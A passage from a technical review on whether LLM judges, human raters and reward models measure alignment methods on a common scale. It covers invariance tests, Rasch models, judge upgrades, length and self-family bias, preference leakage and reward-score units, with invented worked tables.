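If the groups are methods and one evaluator scores both, the gap between their average scores is (α_B − α_A) + (λ_B·q_B − λ_A·q_A), and the intercepts no longer cancel. If a judge gives B's responses an extra 0.3 points for clarity because they contain bullet points, its intercept for B is higher, and the 0.3 points look like better quality. Comparing the methods' averages therefore requires scalar invariance.

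| Level reached | Groups are evaluators scoring the same responses | Groups are methods scored by the same evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | At most, which method is better | No comparison of averages |
| Metric | How large the gap is | How much responses vary within each method, but not the gap between averages |
| Scalar | Absolute scores too, even if different evaluators scored A and B | How large the gap is |

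When an evaluator gives yes-or-no verdicts, a failure of invariance between methods means its error rates differ by method, which complicates any correction against human labels.

Configural invariance can hold even when two groups of evaluators measure different qualities. Scores from an LLM judge that rewards length on all four dimensions have one hidden factor, and so do scores from humans who reward quality. If both groups scored the same responses, the researcher can check whether the factors differ by putting all the scores in one model, with one factor for humans and another for judges, and estimating the correlation between them. A low correlation means that the evaluators are responding to different qualities. The combined model is also statistically safer, because the standard multi-group model assumes that each group scored different responses.

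### Running the test

A team that wants to know whether a judge treats methods A and B alike could proceed as follows:

1. Write a rubric with at least four dimensions. With only three, a one-factor model can reproduce almost any set of correlations, so its fit shows nothing.
2. Collect scores on at least a few hundred responses from each method, and calculate standard errors that allow for both methods having answered the same prompts.
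3. Fit the factor model to each method separately. If it fits either one badly, stop there, because the dimensions don't form a single quality.
4. Fit both methods together with free loadings, then with equal loadings, then with equal intercepts as well.
5. Compare the fit after each step. A statistical test shows whether the added constraint made the fit significantly worse. With large samples this test rejects trivial differences, so psychologists also look at the comparative fit index, which is 1 for an excellent fit, and commonly accept a constraint if the index falls by no more than 0.01. They developed that rule for questionnaires, so it is only a rough guide for judge scores.

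If a step fails, the researcher finds the dimension responsible and lets its loading or intercept differ between the groups, which is called partial invariance. The dimensions whose loadings and intercepts stay equal are the anchor items, and they set the common scale on which the methods are compared.

The invented figures below show how the test works and where it fails. In this example, B is truly better by 0.4 units, and each column gives the gaps a judge would report.

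| Dimension | Loading | No bias | Judge overrates B's clarity | Judge overrates B in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Completeness | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Relevance | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Clarity | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If the judge overrates B only on clarity, the gap between the methods on clarity is out of proportion to its loading. A model with equal intercepts then fits badly, and freeing the clarity intercept gives the correct estimate, 0.4, from the other three dimensions. If the judge overrates B in general, every gap is in proportion to its loading, so the model fits perfectly even though its estimate, 0.7, is too high. A test of invariance between methods can therefore detect uneven favouritism, but detecting uniform favouritism requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or an answer key.

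The choice of anchors has a similar weakness. If two of the four dimensions favour B and two do not, the scores alone can't show which pair is biased. Researchers should choose the anchors before seeing the results, and for a reason that doesn't depend on the judge. Factual accuracy is a good anchor if someone can check the facts.

### Rasch models and the interaction term

A factor model treats rubric scores as continuous and needs several dimensions. For ratings in a few ordered categories, researchers can use the many-facet Rasch model, the ordinal model from the earlier example of rated summaries. It belongs to item response theory, a family of models that educational testers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. For response n, dimension i and evaluator j,

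log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − s_j − τ_k

P_k is the probability of score k, θ is the quality of the response, δ is the strictness of the dimension, s is the evaluator's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for moving up to score k.

To test for favouritism, the researcher subtracts one more term, β_jm, for evaluator j and method m. If it is zero for every method, the evaluator is equally severe with all of them. A value of −0.4 for method B means the evaluator is more generous to B than its general severity predicts, which multiplies B's odds of getting the next higher score by e^0.4, or 1.49. A similar term, μ_ij, shows whether the evaluator is unusually harsh or lenient on one rubric dimension. Testers call such effects differential functioning.

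The interaction terms compare each judge with the rest of the panel, so they miss any bias that all the judges share. To correct for this, researchers can first estimate θ and δ from human ratings, then hold them fixed while adding the LLM judges. The interaction terms then measure how far each judge departs from the human scale.

The Rasch model also assumes that every evaluator separates good responses from bad ones equally sharply, which amounts to equal loadings. An evaluator that gives every response nearly the same score violates this assumption, so the model fits its scores poorly. Researchers in the Rasch tradition treat the poor fit as a finding about the evaluator. Others switch to a graded response model, which has a separate sharpness parameter for each evaluator.

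### Humans and LLMs on one scale

Almost all the published evidence concerns ratings of texts such as social media comments, essays and summaries. It shows which kinds of failure occur, but not how often they affect comparisons between alignment methods.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used an existing hate-speech scale built with a Rasch model from 11,143 people's ratings of 50,070 comments. Raters answer ten questions about each comment, from whether it is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. Nine LLMs answered the same questions about up to 5,990 of the comments. A scale calibrated on the LLMs' answers alone put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide lay much further from the mild questions on the LLMs' scale than on the human scale, so a comment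 had to be more extreme before an LLM would answer yes to them.

All nine LLMs, when placed on the human scale, rated comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. That difference in severity would cancel out when two methods are compared, but interactions between LLM and question would not. Of the 90 combinations of LLM and question, 30 showed a significant interaction, when chance would produce at most nine. Given their general severity, the LLMs applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than expected and were generally less ready to agree that a comment was dehumanizing or violent. If two safety methods differ mainly in how often their responses are dehumanizing, human and LLM raters could therefore report quite different gaps, despite the correlation of 0.916.

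Sachdeva and Boudol also tested whether the LLMs rated comments differently depending on which group the comment targeted. A test of whether evaluators favour one alignment method would have the same form. The difference was significant for 82 of the 126 combinations of LLM and target group, and every LLM was more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than the human scale predicted. With this many ratings, even small effects reach significance, so the size of the odds ratios matters more than the number of significant results. Reversing the order of the questions had a substantial effect on the four least capable models, reducing their odds of choosing the next more hateful answer by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84.

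Agreement among the LLMs did not reveal the problems with the scale. They agreed well on the violence question (Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.758), but the thresholds between its answer options were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably indicate a more violent comment.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) fitted graded response models to seven judges' ratings of summaries, dialogues, chat responses and images. It first checked whether typos, line breaks and synonyms in a judge's prompt changed how the judge's scores related to quality. No judge met the paper's standards on every criterion. On helpfulness, GPT-4o passed with 8% variation across prompts and a reliability of 0.84, while GPT-4o mini failed on both measures, with 30% variation and a reliability of 0.67.

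They required a reliability of at least 0.7 and took a lower figure as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that such coefficients depend partly on the responses being judged. In simulations, changing only the spread of the answers moved a similar coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68, while the judge's error rate stayed the same. This may explain why all seven judges had reliabilities of only 0.34 to 0.53 when asked whether a dialogue was understandable, since the answer to that yes-or-no question may nearly always have been yes. The test for sensitivity to the prompt is more useful because it varies how the responses are judged.

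Choi and colleagues then compared the judges with humans and gave examples of two levels of failure. For the coherence of summaries, each judge's estimate of quality rose steadily with the human score, but at different rates. The judges and humans apparently responded to the same quality on different scales, which is a failure of metric invariance. For the visual quality of edited images, some judges' estimates levelled off or fell as the human score rose. Rescaling cannot correct this, because those judges were responding to a different quality from the one humans scored.

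*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, a Rasch study of SummEval, found that agreement between LLM judges and human raters also depends on which judges and raters are compared. Across 1,600 summaries, quality estimates from 17 small open-weight judges correlated at 0.37 with estimates from eight human raters (five crowd workers and three experts). With only the seven larger judges and the three experts, the rank correlation was 0.69.

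The same study measured how hard each summary was to rate by how far its ratings fell from the fitted model's predictions, and found that humans and LLM judges had trouble with different summaries. On factual consistency, 74.7% of summaries were harder than average for the judges and 50.8% for the humans, while on coherence the figures were 34.8% and 57.3%. Summaries made by copying sentences from the article were hard for the judges 51.8% of the time and for the humans 38.9%, but humans had slightly more trouble with summaries written in new words. The correlation between the two groups' difficulties was only 0.145, which probably understates how much they share because averages of eight human ratings are noisy. The differences between dimensions are more informative, and suggest that LLM judges are less dependable on consistency with the source, where methods that reduce fabrication should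 differ most.

### Rubric dimensions that collapse into one

A test of invariance needs rubric criteria that provide separate information. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found that criteria often overlap. Four LLM judges compared finished models' responses on Arena-Hard, scoring correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria exceeded 0.93. Correctness and completeness may well go together, but it is hard to believe that the safest responses are almost always the most concise.

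Five scores that all reflect one general impression would easily pass a test of invariance. If the judge favours method B, all five scores rise together, as in the last column of the invented table, and the fit stays perfect. Feuer and colleagues also found that the five criteria often failed to explain the overall verdict, leaving 26% of its variance unexplained for GPT-4o mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Part of this may be due to faulty output rather than the judging, because the software recorded a tie whenever it could not extract an answer.

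Humans and LLM judges both show what psychologists call the halo effect, in which a general impression spreads across separate scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured it in a preregistered audit of 12 LLM judges that scored 977 Brazilian exam essays and 1,400 American school essays. The audit used the correlation that remains between rubric dimensions after a Rasch model accounts for essay quality. In the planned comparison, this correlation was 0.26 for the LLM judges and 0.15 for trained human raters, but the judges had scored Brazilian essays and the humans had scored American ones, on different rubrics.

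When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same American essays on the same traits, the result reversed. The judges' median was 0.19 on one set of essays, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on another, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli decided to run this check only after seeing the first result and considers the question open. The reversal is a good reason to distrust any comparison of humans and judges that doesn't use the same texts and rubric.

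Scoring each dimension in a separate call reduces the problem. Among six cheap judges, it cut the median halo on the Brazilian essays from 0.31 to 0.16. On Arena-Hard, it changed the raw scores considerably but preserved the ranking of the models. A team that plans to test for invariance should use separate calls for every method.

The same audit shows that judges can correlate about equally well with human scores and still use the scale differently. The 12 judges' correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. On two of the four American essay sets, the judges also compressed the scale: relative to human raters, they scored strong essays lower than weak ones. They did not do this on the third set, and they did the opposite on the fourth. A judge that compresses the scale would understate the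 gap between a good method and a poor one, and these results suggest that how much it does so depends on the task as well as the judge.

### Direct tests are missing

No published multi-group factor analysis appears to compare humans and LLM judges scoring the same responses on the same rubric, or to treat alignment methods as the groups. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) set out the steps for such an analysis, but for LLMs answering personality questionnaires rather than judging responses. It stopped at the configural level because no model of human personality fitted the LLMs' answers acceptably.

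A few studies come close to testing whether evaluators measure the same quality. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) had three people and an LLM judge use the same rubrics to score work that participants had produced with GPT or Claude models. The judge scored the GPT work 0.33 points above the human average and the Claude work 0.15 points above it. A difference in intercepts could produce this 0.18-point gap, and it would shift a comparison of the two families by the same amount. The gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so the result is consistent with either a real bias or none.

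Agreement also varies greatly with the quality being rated. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and LLM ratings of 300 model outputs on five traits. The correlation was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, even though the sample deliberately included a wide range of scores, which tends to raise correlations. A study of whether a method makes models less deferential should not assume that LLM judges and humans are rating the same quality.

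*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) represents each rater's scores as a direction, with a smaller angle between two raters meaning that they judge more similarly. On an objective measure of task quality, the angle between LLM judges and humans was 60.7°, only slightly larger than the 56.4° between humans. On more subjective rubrics, the LLM judges clustered together and were further from the humans. This makes objective dimensions better candidates for anchors.

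### Replacing the judge with a newer version

The same tests apply when a developer releases a new version of a judge, with the old and new versions treated as two groups of evaluators. Yang and colleagues point out that a changed result after an upgrade is ambiguous, since the new judge may be more accurate, have different biases, or produce output that the software reads differently. Only two of the 18 upgrade steps they tested brought a statistically reliable gain in accuracy, and both replaced the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up.

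Zhang and Yang (2026) examined three upgrades to LLM judges in a preregistered study, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. The old and new versions of each judge scored the same research proposals, some with flaws that expert reviewers had confirmed. The upgrades failed in different ways.

Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals by 0.80 standard deviations and more lenient on strong ones by 0.43. These shifts partly cancelled out, so the average shift was only 0.11. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, and its lists of defects distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so anyone reading only its comments would have noticed nothing wrong. The same version worked normally on code reviews.

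Zhang and Yang used these cases to derive a rule to apply to about 48 known examples, or anchors, before using a new version. The checks run in the order shown in the table.

| Check | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge stopped distinguishing? | More than half of all scores are identical, or sound and flawed examples differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Do not use the new version |
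| Has the order changed? | The versions' rankings agree less than either version agrees with itself on a second run | Rescore everything, or keep the old version |
| Has only the level changed? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of decisions at the cut-off | Recalibrate the scores on the anchors |

These checks roughly follow the levels of invariance. A change in score level corresponds to a difference in intercepts, a judge that no longer distinguishes between proposals has loadings near zero, and a change of order beyond noise suggests that the new version weighs the criteria differently. The comparison with a second run matters because judges are noisy. After the Qwen upgrade, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% were different, but this was only 12 percentage points more than the turnover from running the same version twice. For Gemma, the excess was 35 points.

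The proposed rule has had limited testing. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing data from the three upgrades. They describe the Qwen upgrade as mainly a change of level, yet on the full set of proposals its rankings also fell below the second-run standard, which under their rule would call for rescoring. After setting the thresholds, they applied the rule to two more upgrades, and both met its criteria for recalibration. For the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, recalibrating reduced disagreement at the cut-off from 33% to 19% of decisions on the wider set.

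A shift in a judge's overall severity distorts a comparison of two methods only when different versions of the judge scored them. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted severity, by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000, and in such a comparison any of these shifts would have looked like a gain or loss for the newer method. Researchers can avoid this by keeping every response and rescoring both methods with one version, and rescoring usually costs far less than training did.

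Even then, the new version may produce a different gap. The Gemma upgrade would have added about 1.2 standard deviations to the gap between a method that produces weak proposals and one that produces strong ones, even if neither method changed. A team that tracks its results over time should therefore score a fixed set of responses from both methods with the old and new versions, and compare the gaps as well as the averages. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes in average severity at least 86% of the time, while the smallest change needed about 100. Detecting a change in the gap will usually take more responses, because the gap combines the noise of two averages.

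## Judge biases that favour one method

A judge that prefers long responses changes the score gap between two methods when one produces longer responses than the other. The gap stays the same when their responses are equally long, because the preference raises both scores by the same amount. The same holds for a preference for bullet points, confident wording or text from the judge's own model family.

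### How a preference becomes an interaction

Suppose judge j adds b_j points for every extra 100 words, and method m's responses average f_m hundred words. With b̄ and f̄ as the averages over judges and methods, the length bonus b_j·f_m is the sum of four parts:

- b̄·f̄ is the same for every judge and method, so it cancels.
- (b_j − b̄)·f̄ depends only on the judge. It looks like severity and also cancels.
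- (b_j − b̄)·(f_m − f̄) depends on both, so it adds to the method-by-evaluator interaction, σ²_mj.
- b̄·(f_m − f̄) is the judges' shared preference for length. It varies between methods but not between judges, so it ends up in σ²_m.

If three hypothetical judges add 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 points per 100 words, and method B's responses are 100 words longer than method A's, B's average gain rises by 0.3 points. The judges' disagreement does not reveal this increase. Their departures from the average (−0.2, −0.1 and +0.3) have a variance of 0.07, and half of that, 0.035, is added to σ²_mj because a gap combines two scores. If B's responses were 200 words longer, the average gain would be inflated by twice as much, 0.6 points, and σ²_mj would rise by four times as much, 0.14.

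To estimate this from real scores, a researcher can add length to the mixed model and give each judge its own slope:

`score ~ method + length + (1 + length || judge) + (1|prompt) + (1|method:prompt) + (1|method:judge) + (1|prompt:judge) + (1|method:prompt:judge)`

The `length` variable is a response's word count minus the average word count for its prompt. The researcher fits the model without the length terms and then with them. The proportional drop in the `method:judge` variance is the share of the interaction that length accounts for, and the change in the `method` coefficient is the part of the gap between methods that is associated with length.

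Each judge must have a separate slope for length. When every judge scores every response, a response has the same length for all of them, so a common slope can't explain why they disagree. It can change the estimated gap, but it barely changes σ²_mj.

This analysis only works if the length difference varies from prompt to prompt. If B always wrote 100 words more than A, no analysis could separate the effect of length from the effect of the method. With three or four judges, the estimate of σ²_mj is very rough, so the estimated share is too. The slope also includes any real quality that comes with length, such as a step that the shorter response left out.

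### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues' correction for AlpacaEval 2 applies a similar idea to preferences. They model the log-odds that the judge prefers method m's response to the baseline b's on prompt x as

θ_m − θ_b + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x

The θ terms represent general quality. Δ is the difference in length, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function levels off, so a few extremely long responses don't dominate. γ_x is the prompt's difficulty, and the ψ terms let difficulty affect each model differently. After the model is fitted, the length term is set to zero and the predicted probabilities are averaged over the prompts.

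Suppose θ_m − θ_b is 0.2, φ is 0.8, and the method's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the difficulty term, the method's log-odds of winning are 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.81, which is a 69% chance. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.2, which is a 55% chance.

The case for controlling length is that a developer can otherwise raise a model's score without improving the model. On AlpacaEval, telling a model to give more detail raised its score. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025), an earlier paper from Feuer's group, argued more broadly that LLM judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. It found that their preferences did not correlate with separate measures of safety, knowledge and instruction-following. Style affects human votes too. In August 2024 LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, reported that its ranking changed when it controlled for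 length and formatting.

Setting the length term to zero can remove part of a method's real benefit. If DPO teaches a model to show its working and users find that helpful, the extra words are how the method improved the responses. The regression can't separate useful detail from padding, since both make the response longer and both may raise its score.

People also can't always tell added length from added content. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tried to lengthen scientific claims without changing what they asserted. Three annotators nearly always agreed that changes to formatting, word order and register preserved a claim's meaning, but their agreement was only 0.69 on padding and 0.40 on elaboration, so the researchers dropped both kinds of edit. Some of the padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim.

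A paper should report both the raw and length-controlled win rates because they measure different things. The raw rate estimates how often the judge prefers one method's responses as users would receive them, while the controlled rate estimates how often it would prefer them if both methods wrote equally long responses. When one method almost always writes more, the controlled rate is an extrapolation, because the data contain almost no pairs of similar length.

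A judge's length bias is the difference between its preference for length and that of the people it stands in for. If both reward an extra 100 words equally, correcting only the judge for length would move its results further from theirs.

A more direct approach is to ask for responses of a fixed length. On the three public benchmarks, Anand found correlations of 0.21 to 0.25 between the length and score of responses to the same prompt. On the screened set, where prompts stated length and format limits, the correlation was −0.004. That set differed in other ways, so the limits may not explain the whole difference, and its results apply only to requests that state a length.

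### What surface form can predict

Researchers usually validate a judge by its agreement with human preferences, but those preferences may be predictable from style. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation, formatting, hedging words and short strings of characters, then tested how often the predictors picked the preferred response in a pair, where guessing would be right half the time.

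| Label set | Source of the labels | Correct from surface form alone |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Roles assigned when the pairs were built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Roles assigned when the pairs were built | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Roles assigned when the pairs were built | 54.7% |

The last three are benchmarks for reward models. RewardBench was designed to stop evaluators from succeeding by choosing the longer response, but it overcorrects, and choosing the shorter one is right on 59.7% of pairs. Results on RM-Bench were closest to chance because it presents each pair at three levels of style, so style is a weak clue to the right answer.

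Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human preferences on MT-Bench over 80% of the time. That is about 30 points above guessing, but only about 13 above the agreement reached using surface form alone. This doesn't show that GPT-4 judged by form or that the human votes are faulty. People may really prefer longer, better-formatted answers, and the study cannot separate that preference from error in the votes.

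A judge that ignores irrelevant changes can still be invalid. In the same study, seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of edits that should not have mattered, but changed it on only 31.9% of edits that made a claim overreach its evidence. They detected 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers and 21.0% of deleted hedges. Such judges would give little credit to an alignment method whose main benefit was fewer overconfident claims.

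### Preference for the judge's own family

A common way to measure self-preference is to subtract the average score a judge gives other models' outputs from the average it gives its own. As Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface*, this difference also includes any real advantage in quality that the judge's outputs have.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this can mislead, using four families of finished open-weight models. Each family supplied a judge and responses to 194 prompts. Every judge compared every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments, and no judge assessed its own responses. A family's support is its share of wins, counting half a win when a judge changed its choice after the order was reversed.

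| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Common statistic | Corrected lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

The common statistic compares one judge's support for different candidates. The Qwen judge's support for the four families must add up to 2, so with 0.620 for one family, the other three average (2 − 0.620)/3 = 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The corrected lift compares support for the same candidate across judges, which gives 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076.

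The common statistic and the corrected lift disagree because only the common statistic includes the candidate's general strength. Judge j's support for candidate c can be written as 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc, where b_c is the candidate's general strength and γ_jc is the interaction between judge and candidate. For family f, the common statistic equals (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff), while the corrected lift equals (4/3)γ_ff. Qwen was the strongest candidate, which added 0.084 to its common statistic. Yi was the weakest, which subtracted 0.080 and hid a lift as large as Qwen's. Across the four families, the common statistic had a correlation of 0.95 with candidate strength.

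The average lift of 6.7 percentage points is about the size of the median published gain in win rate. It somewhat overstates the advantage compared with a neutral judge, because in one comparison out of three the "other" judge is the opponent's own, which favours the opponent. If every judge favours its own family by the same amount, that amount is three-quarters of the lift, or about 5 points.

The direction of the effect was more consistent than its size. A rerun with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave an effect of 6.6 points, but removing the Qwen judge cut it to 3.7. Across 72 variations of the analysis, it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. The judges were also far more sensitive to order than those behind Anand's 8.6-point position advantage. They changed their choice on 55.4% of pairs when the order was reversed, and counting those pairs as ties dilutes any family preference.

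Awuni and colleagues argue that differences in quality do not explain the lift, partly because adding human labels to the model barely changed the same-family coefficient (from 0.370 to 0.382). This check is weaker than it looks because each pair has the same human label whichever judge assesses it. In a fully crossed design, the labels could therefore hardly have explained a difference between judges. The lift shows that judges disagree systematically, but not which of them is right. A better test would measure whether each judge departs from the human verdict in favour of its own family more often than the other judges do.

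Their test of familiarity is more informative because a response's predictability varies between judges. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of their own family's text as to each token of other families' text. Adding this measure to the statistical model cut the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, which reduced the advantage in odds from 35% to 12%. Familiarity is therefore associated with much of the preference, but it may not cause it. Adding a variable to this type of model can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons, and text that is more predictable to a judge may also deserve the higher rating that judge gives it.

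A model's preference for its own answers is sometimes justified. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers and found that when stronger models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually better. The preference was harmful when a model favoured its own wrong answer, which happened less often when it reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

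### When the judge's family supplied the training data

A judge's preference for its own model family should largely cancel out when two methods start from the same SFT model, since both trained models belong to the same family. Training data can reintroduce this bias, because many teams use a language model to write example responses or to label which of two responses is better, and may then use a related model as the judge.

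Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, studied three relationships between a judge and the model that generated the training data: they are the same model, one was trained from the other, or both belong to the same family. Across several base models and benchmarks, judges favoured models trained on a related model's data. The researchers consider this bias harder to detect than those already known. Readers can easily miss it, because a paper may name its judge and its base model without saying clearly who labelled the preferences.

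Suppose method A learns from human preferences, method B learns from a GPT model's preferences, and another GPT model judges the results. B could score higher because the method is better, because its labels are better, or because of leakage, meaning that B has learned preferences the labeller shares with the judge. Training both methods on the same labels removes the difference in labels but not necessarily the leakage, since a method that fits the labels more closely may learn more of those shared preferences. The labeller and judge are most closely related when the same reward model both trains and tests a method.

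A team can measure leakage by training the same method twice, once with labels from each of two model families, and having judges from both families score each result. The figures below are invented and show gains in win rate over the SFT model, in percentage points.

| Source of preference labels | Judge from family G | Judge from family H |
|---|---|---|
| Family G | +9 | +4 |
| Family H | +5 | +8 |

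Leakage is half of (9 − 4) + (8 − 5), or 4 points. A judge's general liking for the method cancels out of this figure, as does any difference in label quality. The average gain measured by unrelated judges, 4.5 points, is the better estimate of what the method achieved. Repeating the exercise for a second method would show whether leakage favours one of them.

### Why estimates of the size differ

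Some researchers find these biases large and others find them negligible. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench and found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that length bias is a much smaller practical concern than it was in 2023, at least under their one pairwise rubric and with the models' reasoning suppressed.

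| Study | How judges scored | Bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand | One response at a time, 0–5 | Length | 13–17% of the variance between systems |
| Anand | One response at a time, 0–5 | Judge's own model | 0.8–4.8% of the system-by-judge variance |
| Norman and colleagues | Pairs | Length | Correlation below 0.011 |
| Awuni and colleagues | Pairs | Judge's own family | 3.4–8.4 points of win rate |

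Anand's percentage for length is a share of σ²_m, the variance between systems, while the percentage for self-preference is a share of σ²_mj, the judges' disagreements about systems. The length figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between a system's average length and its average score, and it includes any tendency of better models to write more.

Self-preference can account for only a small share of σ²_mj and still matter in particular comparisons, because it affects only the few cases where a judge scores its own model's output. Suppose all nine of Anand's judges were also among the 14 models tested. Own-model scores would then make up 27 of the 378 combinations of system and judge. With the MT-Bench variance of about 0.029, the reported shares would imply a bonus of roughly 0.06 to 0.14 points in each of those 27, compared with a median published gain of 0.17 on MT-Bench. Anand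 and Awuni's group may therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest, though they also used different judges, and Awuni's were older and less consistent. In a small study, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that judges of short stories favoured their own model family only slightly.

The conflict over length is harder to resolve. Showing two responses side by side may help a judge see that extra words add nothing, which would explain why rubric scores depend more on length than pairwise verdicts do. But Norman and colleagues' correlations are surprisingly small. With about 2,400 pairs, chance would typically produce correlations of around 0.02 even if judges ignored length. The judges saw the same pairs, though, so their chance errors would be similar. Their judges also matched 79% to 85% of the human votes that were not ties, and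 surface form predicts about 67% of such votes. If the judges' disagreements with humans were unrelated to the votes that surface form predicts wrongly, surface form would predict about 61% of the judges' verdicts. Features other than length could account for that, but it is reason enough to check the small correlations with another measure before assuming that length no longer matters.

When two methods start from the same SFT model, length bias is a more likely problem than bias towards a model family, because training often changes how much a model writes but doesn't change its family.

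### Checks to run, in order

1. **Trace the relationships.** List which model family wrote or labelled each method's training data, and which family each judge belongs to. If any judge is more closely related to one method than to the other, leave it out of the main result and report its verdict separately. If none is, family preference is an unlikely explanation for the gap.
2. **Compare the responses before judging them.** Measure length, lists, headings and hedging for both methods on the same prompts. If the methods hardly differ on a feature, a bias towards it can't explain much of the gap, and the later checks can skip it.
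3. **Fit a surface-form baseline.** Train a simple predictor of the judge's verdicts on some prompts and test it on others. Accuracy near 50% means that the measured features explain little. High accuracy justifies neither accepting nor rejecting the gain, but it makes the next two checks necessary.
4. **Add the feature with a separate slope for each judge.** If σ²_mj falls and the gap stays, the judges differ in their taste for the feature but the gain does not depend on it. If the gap shrinks to nearly nothing, the paper can say that judges prefer the method's responses, but not that they would do so at equal length.
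5. **Compare the judges' slopes with human raters' slopes.** If they match, the raw win rate is a fair summary of what these people prefer. If the judges' slopes are steeper, only the excess is bias, and a full length correction would remove too much.
6. **Plant real faults.** Delete a necessary hedge or insert a factual error in a sample of responses, have people confirm that each edit makes the response worse, and judge the responses again. If the judge misses most of these faults, its finding that two methods are equally good says little about the qualities the edits damaged.

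## Reward models as evaluators

A reward model can score thousands of responses quickly, and it gives the same text the same score every time. But its scores are hard to use for comparing alignment methods, because they have no natural unit and because the methods often use a reward model in training, sometimes the same one that evaluates them.

### What a reward score means

Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. In the version that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the probability that a labeller prefers response y₁ to response y₂ on prompt x is

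P = 1/(1 + e^(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/u))

where r is the reward and u is a noise scale. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, which is why rewards have no natural zero. Their unit is arbitrary too, because multiplying all the rewards and u by 4 leaves P unchanged.

Developers usually set u to 1 in training. A response that scores 1 point higher than another then has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. These chances describe one particular set of labels. If a team of labellers picks the better of two responses 90% of the time, a well-fitted reward model scores the responses 2.2 points apart. If a less consistent team picks it 70% of the time, the same two responses score 0.85 points apart.

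In the invented example below, reward model Q multiplies P's rewards by 4 and adds a different constant on each prompt.

| Prompt | P: method A | P: method B | P: gain | Q: method A | Q: method B | Q: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 | +4.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 | −3.0 | 1.0 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Average | | | +0.5 | | | +2.0 |

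Reward models P and Q give the higher score to the same response on every prompt, but method B's gain is 0.5 under P and 2 under Q. The average gain is 1.25, and Q contributes 80% of it only because its unit is smaller.

Uneven stretching can turn an average gain into a loss. A third reward model with gains of +0.3, +0.3 and −1.5 would also rank the two responses the same way on every prompt, but B would have an average loss of 0.3. No change of unit would make that average agree with the other two. Counting wins removes the disagreement, because B wins two of the three prompts under all three models, but it ignores the size of each gap.

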